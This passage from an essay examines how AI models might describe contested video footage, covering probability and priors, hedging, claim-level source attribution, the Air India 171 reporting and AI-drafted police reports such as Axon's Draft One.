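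Now imagine 100 recordings like this one. In 25 of them the object is a gun and in 75 it is a phone. If guns show up as dark shapes 80% of the time and phones 40% of the time, there will be 20 dark guns and 30 dark phones. Of the 50 recordings with a dark shape, 20 involve a gun, so the chance of a gun is 40%. The same calculation is quicker in odds:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/3 × 2 = 2/3

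Odds of two to three are a 40% chance.

The dark shape is evidence for a gun, yet the object is still more likely to be a phone. "The shape is twice as likely if the object is a gun" is easy to mistake for "the object is twice as likely to be a gun", which would mean a 67% chance of a gun. A model that reports a likelihood ratio should therefore add, in plain words, that the ratio alone doesn't show which is more probable. On the analysts' scale, 40% counts as "unlikely", which many people would probably take to mean something lower. "A phone is somewhat more likely than a gun" would be clearer.

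### Why the shout cannot simply be multiplied in

The officer's shout seems to be a second piece of evidence. If an officer is three times as likely to shout "gun!" when there is a gun, multiplying the odds again would give 2/3 × 3 = 2, or a 67% chance of a gun. This assumes that, in the imagined recordings, officers shout in 60% of the 20 cases with a dark gun (12 cases) and in 20% of the 30 cases with a dark phone (6 cases), so 12 of the 18 shouts are right.

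But the officer may have shouted because he saw the same dark shape. It was on the ground ten seconds after the shout, and he may have glimpsed it earlier in the man's hand, where it was just as hard to make out. If officers who glimpse a dark shape at night shout "gun!" 60% of the time, whatever it is, they will shout at 12 of the 20 guns and 18 of the 30 phones. The chance of a gun after a shout is then still 40%. If they shout at 60% of the guns but only 40% of the phones, the chance rises to 50%.

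The correct multiplier is therefore how much more likely the shout is with a gun than with a phone, *given that the object already looks like a dark shape*. That multiplier could be large, because the officer may have stood closer than the camera, at a better angle, and seen a barrel. The recording doesn't show what he saw, so a model can't choose between 40% and 67%. The bangs raise the same difficulty. If one officer shouted and another fired because of the shout, the shape, the shout and the shots may all come from a single glimpse. A summary that lists them as three separate signs of a gun would make the case look much stronger than it is.

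A model can explain in a sentence that the shout adds to the evidence of a gun only as far as the officer could see something the camera didn't record.

### Where the 25% comes from

The prior was invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. With the same dark shape and the same likelihood ratio of 2, different starting points give these results:

| Chance of a gun before considering the shape | Chance afterwards | Term on the analysts' scale |
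|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | Very unlikely |
| 25% | 40% | Unlikely |
| 50% | 67% | Likely |
| 75% | 86% | Very likely |

Someone might defend starting from either the proportion of people stopped by police who turn out to have a gun, which in most places would be low, or the proportion among people whom police shoot, which would be much higher. The higher figure comes from encounters in which officers had already decided they were in danger, often after a shout like the one in the clip, so a model that started from it and then added the shout would count the shout twice. In practice, a language model is unlikely to look up either figure. Its prior comes from the mix of news reports, police statements and fiction it learned from, and it may be unable to explain accurately where the number came from.

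The most serious objection to stating conclusions is that such a prior can bias the description of a video. Police find guns where they search for them, so records from a heavily searched neighbourhood will make its residents look more dangerous than people whom nobody searches. A model that learned from those records might give a higher chance of a gun because of the street or the man's race, and the reader would see only "probably a gun". A defendant might add that nobody should assign him a one in four chance of being armed before looking at the evidence. In *Algorithms on Trial*, Sallavaci similarly asks whether probabilistic reporting of forensic evidence in court infringes the presumption of innocence.

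Defenders of stated probabilities reply that readers will apply a prior of their own if the model leaves its prior out. A person who reads "a dark object is visible on the ground" still decides what it probably was, using assumptions that may be worse than the model's and that nobody can inspect. If the model writes "assuming that about a quarter of people in this situation have a gun", a lawyer or a relative can challenge the assumption. This is a good reply when the reader is a lawyer, but someone who asks a chatbot about a video on a phone is less likely to challenge the assumption.

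The forensic method offers a better answer, because the model can report how strongly the picture supports each account and leave the prior to the reader. This still requires judgment, since "twice as likely" is an estimate, but it concerns how objects look on camera rather than what sort of person the man was.

Priors also matter less as the evidence gets stronger. Suppose a sharp frame showed a barrel and a trigger guard, and that such an image was a thousand times more likely if the object was a gun than if it was a phone. Someone who started at a 10% probability of a gun would end at about 99.1%, and someone who started at 50% would end at 99.9%. This suggests that an AI should state a conclusion outright if it would hold for any reasonable starting point, and otherwise give the direction and rough strength of the evidence. It could probably state that the man was shot, but without a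 frame that sharp it should not state that the object was a gun, because the answer ranges from "very unlikely" to "very likely" depending on the starting point.

An investigator who is only deciding where to search still needs the model's best guess, prior included.

### A number that looks like a measurement

Nobody measured anything to arrive at "a 40% chance that the object is a gun", though it reads like the output of an instrument. Forensic scientists disagree about whether such numbers are acceptable. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* defends the strict position that a practitioner must calculate the ratio from measurements of a relevant population, treat it as an estimate of a true but unknown value, and report how precise it is. The paper explicitly rejects ratios based on personal probabilities. By that standard, the "twice as likely" in the example is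 worthless. To meet it, someone would have to film a few hundred guns and phones on the ground at night with the same model of camera and count how many of each appeared as dark shapes. This is quite possible, but a chatbot will not have done it before answering.

Switching from numbers to words doesn't solve the problem. The same paper criticizes replacing a precise estimate with a verbal expression. A phrase such as "moderately strong support" can sound as official as a figure and be harder to question.

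The main argument for stating confidence as a number is that people can check it. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence are true. If a model attaches numbers to a thousand claims, testers can find out whether it is calibrated. They can't do this with "may have been", which is compatible with any result. This argument supports asking models for numbers during testing more than it supports printing a number beside one claim about a shooting, because a reader who sees only that claim can't check the model's calibration.

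A range is more honest than a single number. If reasonable people could put the prior anywhere from 10% to 50%, the model can write that the chance of a gun is between about 20% and 65%, depending on how common one thinks guns are in such encounters. Few people will mistake that for a measurement, and its width conveys the most important fact about the clip, that it doesn't settle the question.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

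Both companies that make the models have published documents on how they should behave, and these lean towards candour. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and the company uses the text in training. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes Anthropic's wish for standards of honesty "substantially higher" than many people apply to themselves. An independent summary, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, describes honesty as being truthful, calibrated and free of "epistemic cowardice", which means giving vague answers to stay out of trouble. It also quotes Anthropic's view that excessive caution is as real a risk as harm or dishonesty. A narration that says only "a dark object" because a guess might cause trouble would fall short of these standards, and so would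 one that named a gun with more confidence than the picture supports.

OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists honesty and transparency among them, which OpenAI takes to include being truthful about the model's uncertainty. The model should also approach questions objectively by default and, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. This matters for contested footage because the way a person asks about a shooting often reveals which answer they hope for.

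In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. The October 2025 edition had more detail relevant to narration. Under OpenAI (2025), a model lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. A model that thinks the object was probably a phone, but writes only that it was dark, comes close to lying by omission.

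The 2025 edition also ruled out "false neutrality or excessive qualifications", but only where there was no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective. Contested events have opposing perspectives, so the rule covers only the parts that nobody disputes, such as the fall. For the rest, OpenAI wanted the model to describe each significant view fairly and give it space in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This is similar to asking how well each account explains the recording.

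These documents describe aims, and Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Whether training can produce calibrated narration is a separate question. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases, which would include a dark shape on the ground at night.

### Useful hedges and blanket hedges

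A hedge is wording that signals less than full confidence, such as "appears to" or "probably". A model trying to be candid about uncertainty can easily end up hedging everything:

> The man may have been reaching for something, possibly a weapon, but it is difficult to be certain.

The sentence makes readers think of a weapon despite its four hedges. Readers also can't tell from the hedges what is in doubt: whether he moved his hand, whether he was reaching for anything, or whether the thing was a weapon.

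Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complained that the newest models add caveats by reflex, with little relation to whether the claim is true. This is one user's impression, based on conversation rather than video, but it identifies the problem with blanket hedging. A hedge is informative only if the model leaves it out when it is sure. If a model writes "appears to" equally often before true and false claims, the phrase has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help the reader tell them apart.

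A useful hedge names the doubtful point and gives the reason for the doubt. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence likewise tells analysts to note the causes of uncertainty and, where appropriate, to identify what would change their minds. A reader can act on the reason. An investigator who reads only "It may have been a weapon" doesn't know what to check next, but one who reads "The object is too dark to identify" can look for a better picture. If the investigator reads "No frame shows who fired", they can look for another camera.

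If the sergeant had given a reason for hedging about the glove, that would also have answered part of Chief Justice Rabner's complaint about the hedge. The jury would have understood from "The picture is blurred, but he seems to pull something off his left hand" that the doubt came from the quality of the picture.

For the invented clip, the model could give the plain description from 0:18 to 0:31 and then continue:

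> The man was very likely shot, because he falls about a second after the second bang and nothing else in the picture would explain it. The shooter is out of view. The object on the ground is too dark to identify. It could be a gun or a phone, and the clip does not show whether the man was carrying it. The shout suggests that someone believed he had a gun, but that person may have been reacting to the same unclear shape. A list of what police recovered would settle what the object was. The recording does not establish what the man intended.

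This description is longer than the one before it, and it uses only one probability phrase, "very likely", because only one of the disputed conclusions is well enough supported to justify one. A blind user would learn roughly what a sighted viewer would think, including where a sighted viewer ought to hesitate. How useful this is depends largely on whether people notice the hesitation or remember only the gun. Researchers have tested this in experiments on how readers interpret hedges.

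## The case for attributing every claim to its source

A model that calls it "very likely" that the man was shot has weighed the evidence for the reader. Under the third proposal, the model leaves that to the reader and attributes each claim to the person, document or moment of the recording on which it rests. Attribution lets the model report claims that the New Jersey limits would keep out, such as a police statement that the man was armed, without estimating whether they are true.

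### What "police said" does

Reporters routinely attribute claims to their sources. A news agency's story about a shooting might say that a man "reached for a weapon, police said", and that "video reviewed by the agency shows" him falling beside a car. The first phrase makes the police responsible for the claim, so the sentence stays true even if they were wrong about the weapon. The second makes the agency responsible, because its journalists have watched the video and vouch for what they saw. A model that writes "the video shows him reaching for a weapon" also takes responsibility for the claim, usually unintentionally.

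Human rights investigators need more detail than "police said", because someone may later challenge their evidence in court. The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, launched in 2020 by the UN Human Rights Office and the University of California, Berkeley's Human Rights Center, guides people who investigate abuses using videos and posts that strangers put online. It tells them to examine the source (who posted the item first, and why), the technical data in the file, and the content, such as whether the buildings match the claimed place. They also record where and when they found each item and preserve a copy, so that others can repeat the check. For a model, the equivalent is to give the exact second in the recording, or the date and title of the police statement.

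### How investigators write down a cockpit recording

Air accident investigators have an older and stricter system. An airliner's cockpit voice recorder captures the pilots' speech and other cockpit sounds. As the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, explains in *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, American law forbids it to release the audio. The NTSB releases a transcript of the relevant parts instead. The public is therefore in the same position as someone who has an AI's summary but no footage.

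The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* (2019) describes how a small group produces the transcript. The group usually includes the aviation regulator, the aircraft's manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, whose interests often conflict. At least one member should be a pilot qualified on that type of aircraft, and some members typically know the crew's voices. The crew are not allowed to take part. Before transcribing anything, the group should listen to the whole recording without stopping. The work often takes more than a day.

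Each entry in the transcript gives a time, a source and the words or sound. Members of the group may establish only "the facts (that is, words and sounds)", and must keep analysis and interpretation out. If they disagree about what they hear, the transcript may include both versions. Senior officials, not the group, decide afterwards which conversation is relevant.

A key at the front of a typical transcript explains the marks. Several of them would be useful for the invented clip.

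| Mark | Meaning | Possible use in the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Question mark after the microphone's code | Unidentified voice | The shout, unless someone recognises the officer |
| Asterisk | Unintelligible word | Anything said under the bangs |
| Round brackets | Doubtful word | "Gun", if it might have been "run" |
| Square brackets | Editor's insertion | A note that two bangs follow |
| Dashes | Break in continuity | A gap in the sound |

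Each mark shows exactly what is in doubt, which a blanket hedge does not. If there is a question mark beside the microphone's code but none beside "gun", readers can tell that the word is clear but who said it is uncertain.

Transcribers describe an identifiable noise as a "sound similar to" an engine or a windscreen wiper, and the NTSB warns them to be careful about tying clicks and thumps to a particular action. The noise should be recognisable out of context. Two bangs just after someone shouts "gun!" will sound like gunshots to almost anyone, but under this rule they should also sound like gunshots to a person who has not heard the shout. A model could apply a similar test by processing the two seconds of audio containing the bangs separately, with no transcript or picture, and writing "sound similar to gunshots" only if it still identified them that way.

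Such care is needed because expectations change what people hear. erebus.co.nz's *The Process*, a page about the Air New Zealand jet that hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, warns that a transcriber with a theory about the cause can be fooled into hearing support for it. A specially trained group produced a handwritten transcript of the cockpit recording. According to erebus.co.nz, the transcript in the official accident report differed from the group's version in 55 ways and caused considerable controversy. The published version gave the usual times and speakers, so a reader could not have told from the page that anyone had changed it.

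Even a faithful transcript loses the tone of voice. NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) quotes someone who listened to an AI reconstruction of cockpit audio and thought the pilots sounded much calmer than they had seemed in the transcript. The reconstruction may have got the tone wrong, and the NTSB's chair called such audio "manipulated". But readers would also form different ideas of the officer's state of mind from "GUN!" than from "gun", though neither spelling measures it.

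### One sentence about Air India flight 171

Even a short, accurately attributed sentence can lead readers to infer a great deal. Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed less than a minute after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published an interim account a month later. The Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) said the account was based on the available facts and contained no conclusion.

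AAIB's *Preliminary Report* (2025) names a source, such as the flight recorder, airport cameras or the airline, for most of its important claims. This helps when sources conflict. Investigators found the thrust levers near idle in the wreckage, but the recorder data showed the levers had stayed at take-off power until impact. Because the AAIB gave both sources, a reader can see the conflict and work out that the crash probably moved the levers.

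The recorder data also showed that about three seconds after lift-off the two engine fuel switches "transitioned" from RUN to CUTOFF, a second apart. The verb leaves open who or what moved them. The AAIB then described the voice recording, in which one pilot "is heard asking the other why did he cutoff". His colleague answered that he had not.

That is its whole account of the exchange. It doesn't give the exact words, the time or which pilot asked. In the NTSB's terms, it is a summary, not a transcript. Like the shout of "gun!" in the clip, the question is evidence of what the speaker believed, in this case about what his colleague had done, and the denial is evidence that the colleague denied it.

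The AAIB only paraphrased the pilots' exchange, but journalists soon presented it as exact words. The headline of The News Minute's *'Why did you cut off fuel?'* gave the exchange in the first person as the pilots' "last words". BBC's *Fuel to engines cut off before Air India crash, preliminary report says* put "why did you cut off?" in quotation marks. DW, the German broadcaster, quoted the AAIB's clumsy wording unchanged, which is the safer choice.

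A second mistake was to confuse the recording with the AAIB's summary of it. The summary doesn't identify the speakers, but a reporter wrote in the BBC's *Why cockpit audio deepens the mystery of Air India crash* that the recording "doesn't clarify who said what". People who know the pilots may well be able to tell their voices apart, and Peter Goelz, a former managing director of the NTSB, told the BBC that investigators normally bring such people in. A narrator therefore has to distinguish "the speaker cannot be identified" from "my source does not identify the speaker".

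Readers also drew opposite conclusions about the cause. The entry for *Preliminary Report, B788 (VT-ANB), vicinity Ahmedabad, India, 2025* in SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, states that the cockpit evidence "confirms" that one of the pilots cut off the fuel. The law firm Stewarts, which is leading claims over the crash, took the same document to mean that neither pilot moved the switches on purpose. Its *Air India flight 171 crash preliminary report* says the pilots were not aware that the fuel had been cut off. Neither reading follows from the sentence. A pilot who asks why his colleague cut off the fuel has noticed that something is wrong, and his question doesn't confirm that the colleague did it.

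Other claims reached the public through several intermediaries. GDN Online's *NTSB chair says media reports on Air India crash are speculative, premature* repeated a Reuters story that the recording supported the view that the captain had cut off the fuel. Reuters got this from an unnamed person familiar with American officials' early assessment. A summary that kept only "the recording supports the view that the captain did it" would make the officials' interpretation look like something anyone could hear on the recording.

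Within a week, the AAIB complained about "selective and unverified reporting", as quoted in PTI's *Too early to draw conclusions on AI plane crash* (2025), where "AI" means Air India. A year later, the bureau told a court that stories blaming the pilots had made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive", according to Reuters' *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026). If the bureau is right, those stories damaged the evidence investigators needed to check whether the pilots were to blame.

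By then the AAIB had transcribed the recording and carried out what it called a psychological autopsy, without saying of whom. Later that month, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026), a minister told parliament that investigators had so far found no defects in the fuel switches' locking mechanism. This makes one mechanical explanation less likely but doesn't show who moved the switches, or whether anyone did. On 18 November 2026, in a case the captain's father had brought to obtain an independent inquiry, the government told India's Supreme Court that the investigation was at its "fag end". Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026) reported no finding about the cause.

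Critics blame the AAIB's sentence for the suspicion that followed. Lazar (2026), in *Remembering AI-171*, called it "neither a quote, nor is the complete narration", and thought the AAIB had worded it to cast suspicion on at least one pilot. Lazar had known the captain for years, and there is no evidence that the AAIB intended this. But the complaint about the sentence's form is sound, because the AAIB chose the most incriminating exchange in a two-hour recording and published it without the details readers would need to weigh it. The AAIB could have held the exchange back until the transcript was ready, or published the lines in full, with times, speakers and any click from the switches.

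This suggests that when a claim is important enough to attribute, a model should give its exact words and exactly when it was made, and say which details are missing and why.

### Languages that require a source

Some languages require speakers to mark the source of a claim, using grammatical forms that linguists call evidentials. In Tuyuca, a language of the Colombian and Brazilian Amazon, a speaker who says that a man played football has to choose among five verb endings, depending on whether the speaker saw the game, heard it, worked it out from traces such as footprints, learned of it from someone else, or assumes it because the man usually plays. Turkish makes fewer distinctions, with one past ending for events the speaker vouches for and another for events the speaker was told about or inferred.

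Tuyuca speakers must choose a verb ending that shows how they know what they are saying. English speakers can add "apparently" or "I heard", but they can also leave these out, and language models learned to write largely from prose in which such markers are optional. A form with a compulsory source field would require an AI to give a source for each claim, much as Tuyuca grammar requires of its speakers. It wouldn't guarantee that the claim is correct, since a Tuyuca speaker who uses the ending for things he saw may still be mistaken about what he saw.

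### A tag for each claim in the clip

A source tag marks where a single claim came from. Five tags cover most of what a model might write about a recording: picture, sound, a speaker's words, outside documents and the model's own inference. They resemble the Tuyuca endings, except that they separate what people say on the recording from what outside documents say, because it helps to know which of the two a claim came from.

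Each row of the scheme needs five fields. The claim should contain one assertion, because "an officer warns his colleagues and fires" would need several tags. The source field takes one of the five tags, plus a name if there is one. The time range shows where to look or listen. The confidence field records the model's confidence level and what it applies to, and the last field lists the alternatives the model could not rule out.

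Suppose the user uploads the invented clip and a police press release, also invented, which says officers recovered a handgun. Six of the rows might read as follows.

| Claim | Source | Time range | Confidence | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His right hand goes to his waist | Picture | 0:20 | Very likely | The camera angle makes another movement look like this |
| A voice shouts "gun!" | Speaker's words; speaker unidentified | 0:21 | Very likely that the word is "gun"; no rating of whether there was one | The word is "run" |
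| Two bangs sound | Sound | 0:22–0:23 | Very likely | One bang and its echo |
| The man was shot | Model's inference from the bangs and the fall | 0:22–0:24 | Very likely | He tripped or dived for cover |
| A dark object is on the ground | Picture | 0:31 | Almost certain | A shadow or a stain |
| Police say they recovered a handgun | Outside document: police press release | None | Certain of the wording; no rating of its truth | It is not the object in the clip; the statement is wrong |

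The second row matters most. A careless narrator would report the shout as "the man had a gun". Under the scheme, the report is "a voice shouts 'gun!' at 0:21", which anyone with the footage can check. "An officer said the man had a gun" looks like a proper attribution but still goes too far, because the voice is unidentified and shouted only one word. That word could mean "he has a gun" or "I think that's a gun", and a model that expands it into a full sentence makes the same mistake the headline writers made with the AAIB's paraphrase.

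The confidence column needs the most care. A model can be certain that the police issued a statement without knowing whether the statement is accurate. If the last row contained only "certain", many readers would think the model was certain about the handgun. For a reported claim, the column therefore has to separate the model's confidence in the wording from any view about whether the claim is true.

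Few people who ask what happened in a 40-second clip want a table. The model can write ordinary prose for them and keep the table underneath for anyone who wants to check a sentence:

> A voice off camera shouts "gun!" (0:21). Two bangs follow, and the man falls (0:22–0:24). He was very likely shot, though the clip does not show who fired. A dark object is visible on the ground (0:31). Police say in a press release that they recovered a handgun, but the clip does not show whether the dark object is that handgun.

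The scheme is only as reliable as its tags. A model could guess the hand movement from the shout and still label it "picture", and we don't yet know whether models can track the sources of their own claims. The time range gives some protection, because anyone who has the table and the footage can check 0:20 and see that there is no such movement.

### What a signed file proves

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, software companies and news organisations, publishes a technical standard for recording where a video file came from, but the standard does not solve this problem. A camera or editing program that follows it attaches a record, called a manifest, which can list the device, the date and any edits. The manifest includes a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and a digital signature. If somebody later alters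 a frame, the hash no longer matches.

A valid manifest is useful evidence about a file. On the invented clip, it could show that a particular body camera produced the footage and that someone trimmed the beginning. A careful reader would then ask what happened before the man turned from the car. But the manifest's value depends on who signed it and on whether each program that handled the file recorded its edits. A missing manifest proves little, because many cameras never create one and many websites remove it when a user uploads a file.

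A manifest does not support a description of the file. The clip could have a valid signature and still come with the sentence "he drew a gun". If the AI company also signed the narration, that signature would show only that its model wrote those words and that nobody had changed them since. A valid signature on the Air India recording would not have shown the public which pilot asked the question. Every statement about what a recording contains therefore needs a source tag, because file-level provenance supports only the statement "this is the recording".

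### False balance and borrowed authority

Critics of attribution in journalism complain that it lets a reporter avoid work. "Police say he had a gun; his family say it was a phone" is accurate, but if a clear video frame shows a phone, the sentence presents a settled question as open. Readers may also assume that two claims presented in the same way have equal support.

A recording is a source too, and a narrator who has checked it should put it first: "At 0:31 the object on the ground is a phone. Police say he had a gun." The model must describe what kind of source each one is, but it need not give each party equal space. Chitra, in *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash*, reports that simulator tests by the Federation of Indian Pilots suggested the fuel switches stayed at RUN in the first seconds of the flight. "The AAIB says the switches moved, but pilots say they did not"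 would be false balance. It would be fairer to write that data from the crashed aircraft recorded the switches changing position, and that a pilots' organisation disputes this on the basis of simulator tests. The reader can then see that one source is a record of the flight itself and the other is an experiment by people with a stake in the result, though the experiment might still turn out to be right.

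This reply works less well when the picture is too dark to show what happened and the parties' statements are the only evidence. The model then has to either list the statements or say which is better supported, which would mean stating conclusions again. Some readers will want it to state them. A man who lost four relatives on flight 171 told the BBC that the preliminary report "reads like a product description", and that he wanted to know exactly what had happened.

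A more serious objection is that attribution can lend credibility to a one-sided account. In the first hours after a police shooting, the police are often the only people making statements, and the man who was shot may be dead. A report that attributes every claim to them will be one-sided even if its sourcing is accurate. After George Floyd died in May 2020, Minneapolis police announced that a man had died after a "medical incident" during an encounter with officers. They said he had resisted and did not mention that an officer had knelt on his neck. A report that attributed each of those claims to the police would have sourced them correctly and still badly misled readers until a bystander's video appeared.

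Recordings can have the same problem, because officers know that their cameras are running. If an officer shouts "stop resisting" and the model writes "an officer tells him to stop resisting", most readers will conclude that the man was resisting, even though the recorded words are one party's description of events.

Careful wording removes some of the borrowed authority. "Said" is neutral, whereas "confirmed", "noted" and "revealed" imply that the claim is true, which was the problem in SKYbrary's entry. The model should also set each reported claim beside whatever the recording contains on the same point, and say when it has only one side's account: "Police say they recovered a handgun. No frame the model received shows anything in the man's hand, and the uploaded material includes no account from him, his family or any other witness."

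## The case for declining to narrate

Some critics hold that an AI should not write the first account of certain events at all, even if it carefully attributes each claim so that readers know whose it is. They have argued this mostly about police reports, which software now drafts in hundreds of American departments.

A police report differs from the narrations discussed so far because the officer who signs it was at the event. Readers take the report as a first-hand account even when it was drafted by a model that was not there. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, point out that nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so the report is often the main account used to resolve a case. Most defendants never reach a trial where a judge could limit what a narrator says.

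### From body camera to signature

The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells Tasers and most of the body cameras that American police wear. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explained how it works in a white paper, Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*:

1. The officer selects a body-camera recording, and the software transcribes its sound.
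2. A language model, which in 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4, turns the transcript into a first-person narrative in the usual style of a police report. Axon's own instructions to the model cover what to include and when to ask the officer for more.
3. The draft contains gaps, each with a prompt for a detail the officer needs to insert.
4. The officer fills the gaps, edits the text and swears that it is true.

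*Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) describes an Oklahoma City sergeant who had searched for suspects with his dog for nearly an hour. He would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing this up, and the software produced a draft in eight seconds. Axon's default settings exclude felonies and arrests, but Stanley quotes its executives as saying that departments were "rapidly turning off the restrictions".

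Draft One works from sound alone. Axon also tried using software to summarise the picture, but gave up before the April 2024 launch. Its chief executive told Murphy and O'Brien that some of the test results were insensitive, though not "overtly racist". Fradella and White (December 2026) and Sainsbury's *AI and the police. Axon's phantom officers and a vanishing audit trail* (2026) still describe an audio product. This could change. Some rival products also analyse the video, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, and Axon helped to develop BodyCam-VQA, the captioning system that receives both picture and transcript.

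### How a shout becomes a fact

A model that has only a transcript of a video cannot observe what the footage shows, so it has to infer what happened from what people said.

| In the recording | In the transcript | In a careless draft |
|---|---|---|
| His right hand goes to his waist | Nothing | "The suspect reached for his waistband", because reports of shootings often include such a line |
| A voice shouts "gun!" | "Gun!" | "I saw that the suspect had a gun" |
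| Two bangs | Possibly nothing | A gap for the officer to fill |
| A dark object is on the ground | Nothing, unless somebody mentions it | "A firearm lay on the ground", if a voice later says "there's the gun" |

The draft in the second row is in the first person, so a word that somebody shouted has become a claim about what the signing officer saw. An ordinary video summary doesn't have this problem. If a colleague shouted the word, the officer may have seen nothing. He can correct the sentence, but after a frightening few seconds he may find it hard to say whether he saw a gun or only heard about one.

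Axon responded to this kind of criticism, in comments published by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, by saying that Draft One works "strictly from the audio transcript" and that the company had calibrated the model to minimise speculation. That should reduce invention by the model, but it does not address inferences that an officer spoke aloud, because those are in the transcript.

Murphy and O'Brien report that some officers have adapted to the software by describing events aloud so that the recording includes what they want in the report, and an Oklahoma City captain expected officers to become "more and more verbal". Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) quotes a deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, who explained that "if they saw something but didn't say it", the camera would not know.

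Narrating aloud can produce good evidence when an officer records a fresh observation, such as "red car, two people inside". But "he's reaching" is an inference, and software that doesn't analyse the video can't check it. Narration also favours the police, since the people they stop are unlikely to know that they should be narrating too.

### The frog in Heber City

In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, found that an AI-drafted report described one of their officers turning into a frog. A sergeant told the television station Fox 13 that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* (2026) identifies the software as Draft One. The film's dialogue was on the recording, but the software mistook where the words came from, which anyone in the room would have known.

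The frog in the draft did no harm because nobody could miss it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a different film might have produced a far more dangerous error. If the television had been showing a crime drama in which a man threatens to shoot his wife, the draft might have included a threat that fitted the call, and an officer who remembered a lot of shouting could easily have signed it.

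Something similar happened in Australia. According to Fradella and White, ABC News reported in October 2026 that Draft One had produced a statement that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. On the footage, the woman said there had been "no threats or anything like that". The officer who caught the error was looking for mistakes while testing the software on an old case.

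In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found a subtler example when they generated police reports with three kinds of AI. In an assault case, they told the model that nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility, but gave no reason. The report stated that the victim had refused to go. The model had filled the gap with the most ordinary explanation, replacing a fact with an inference about the victim's choice. A defence lawyer could use the supposed refusal to argue that the injuries were minor.

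The same researchers asked experienced officers to correct prewritten reports that contained false details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, even one as serious as a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. This was a university exercise, and nobody had trained the officers to edit AI text, so a department with good training might do better.

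Errors that don't involve weapons can matter too. Green (2025), in *AI-Generated Police Reports*, a briefing for elected prosecutors, describes a driver who refuses to let police search his car while his passenger urges him to agree. If the draft report attributes the passenger's consent to the driver, a court may conclude that the search was voluntary. The mistake is easy to make when a transcript doesn't separate the voices well, and the resulting sentence would look normal.

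Departments that judge the software by the errors their officers catch will therefore underestimate its plausible errors. Axon offers an optional setting that tests whether officers read their drafts by inserting silly sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel. Stanley quotes the chief executive as conceding that most agencies didn't want it. Even where a department turns it on, an officer can delete the squirrel without checking the rest of the draft against his memory or the footage. The Federation of American Scientists suggests planting the kinds of error that AI makes, which would be a much better test.

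### The ACLU's objections

Stanley's white paper gives four reasons why police should not use AI to draft reports. One is error and bias. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with African American English, for example, and a language model then builds its narrative on those mistakes. This objection should weaken as the technology improves, and models have improved greatly since GPT-4, but the Australian error shows the problem persisted in late 2026.

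The objection about memory is different, because better software would not remove it. Memory changes when people receive new information about an event, so the ACLU wants officers to give their account before they see any video. An account written from memory gives investigators evidence separate from the recording. If the officer instead edits an AI summary of the recording, they lose that separate evidence, and the summary may have altered his recollection. They may also lose things that no camera records, such as a smell, or the impression that someone was frightened rather than hostile.

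Stanley also worries that a draft could supply a justification after the fact. Suppose an officer searches a car without good reason, and the microphone picks up a background remark that would have given him one. He never heard it, but it appears in his draft. But the US Justice Department's COPS Office reports that users like how the drafts include speech an officer did not notice or does not remember. The Oklahoma City sergeant was pleased that his draft mentioned the colour of the suspects' car, which he didn't remember hearing.

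Both sides have a point, because the value of the extra detail depends on the question. The car's colour helps police find the car even if the officer didn't hear it mentioned. But whether the officer was entitled to stop the car depends on what he knew at the time, and a first-person report that includes everything the microphone recorded misrepresents what he knew.

Stanley's third concern is transparency. Outsiders could not see Axon's instructions to the model, and the company chose not to keep the original drafts, so a defendant could not find out which words came from the officer. His last concern, which the white paper takes from the law professor Andrew Ferguson, is that officers will be less accountable for how they use their discretion. Having to write down the reasons for a stop or a search reminds an officer that he needs them, and lets his supervisor read them. A model that produces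 fluent reasons removes part of that discipline. This is plausible, but Stanley gives no evidence of how strong the effect is, and officers who write dozens of similar reports may already give their reasons by rote.

In August 2026, Stanley added a commercial argument in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, warning that a company that sells equipment to police has an interest in how reports describe that equipment. Axon, for example, makes Tasers, and its software could end up drafting accounts of how officers used them.

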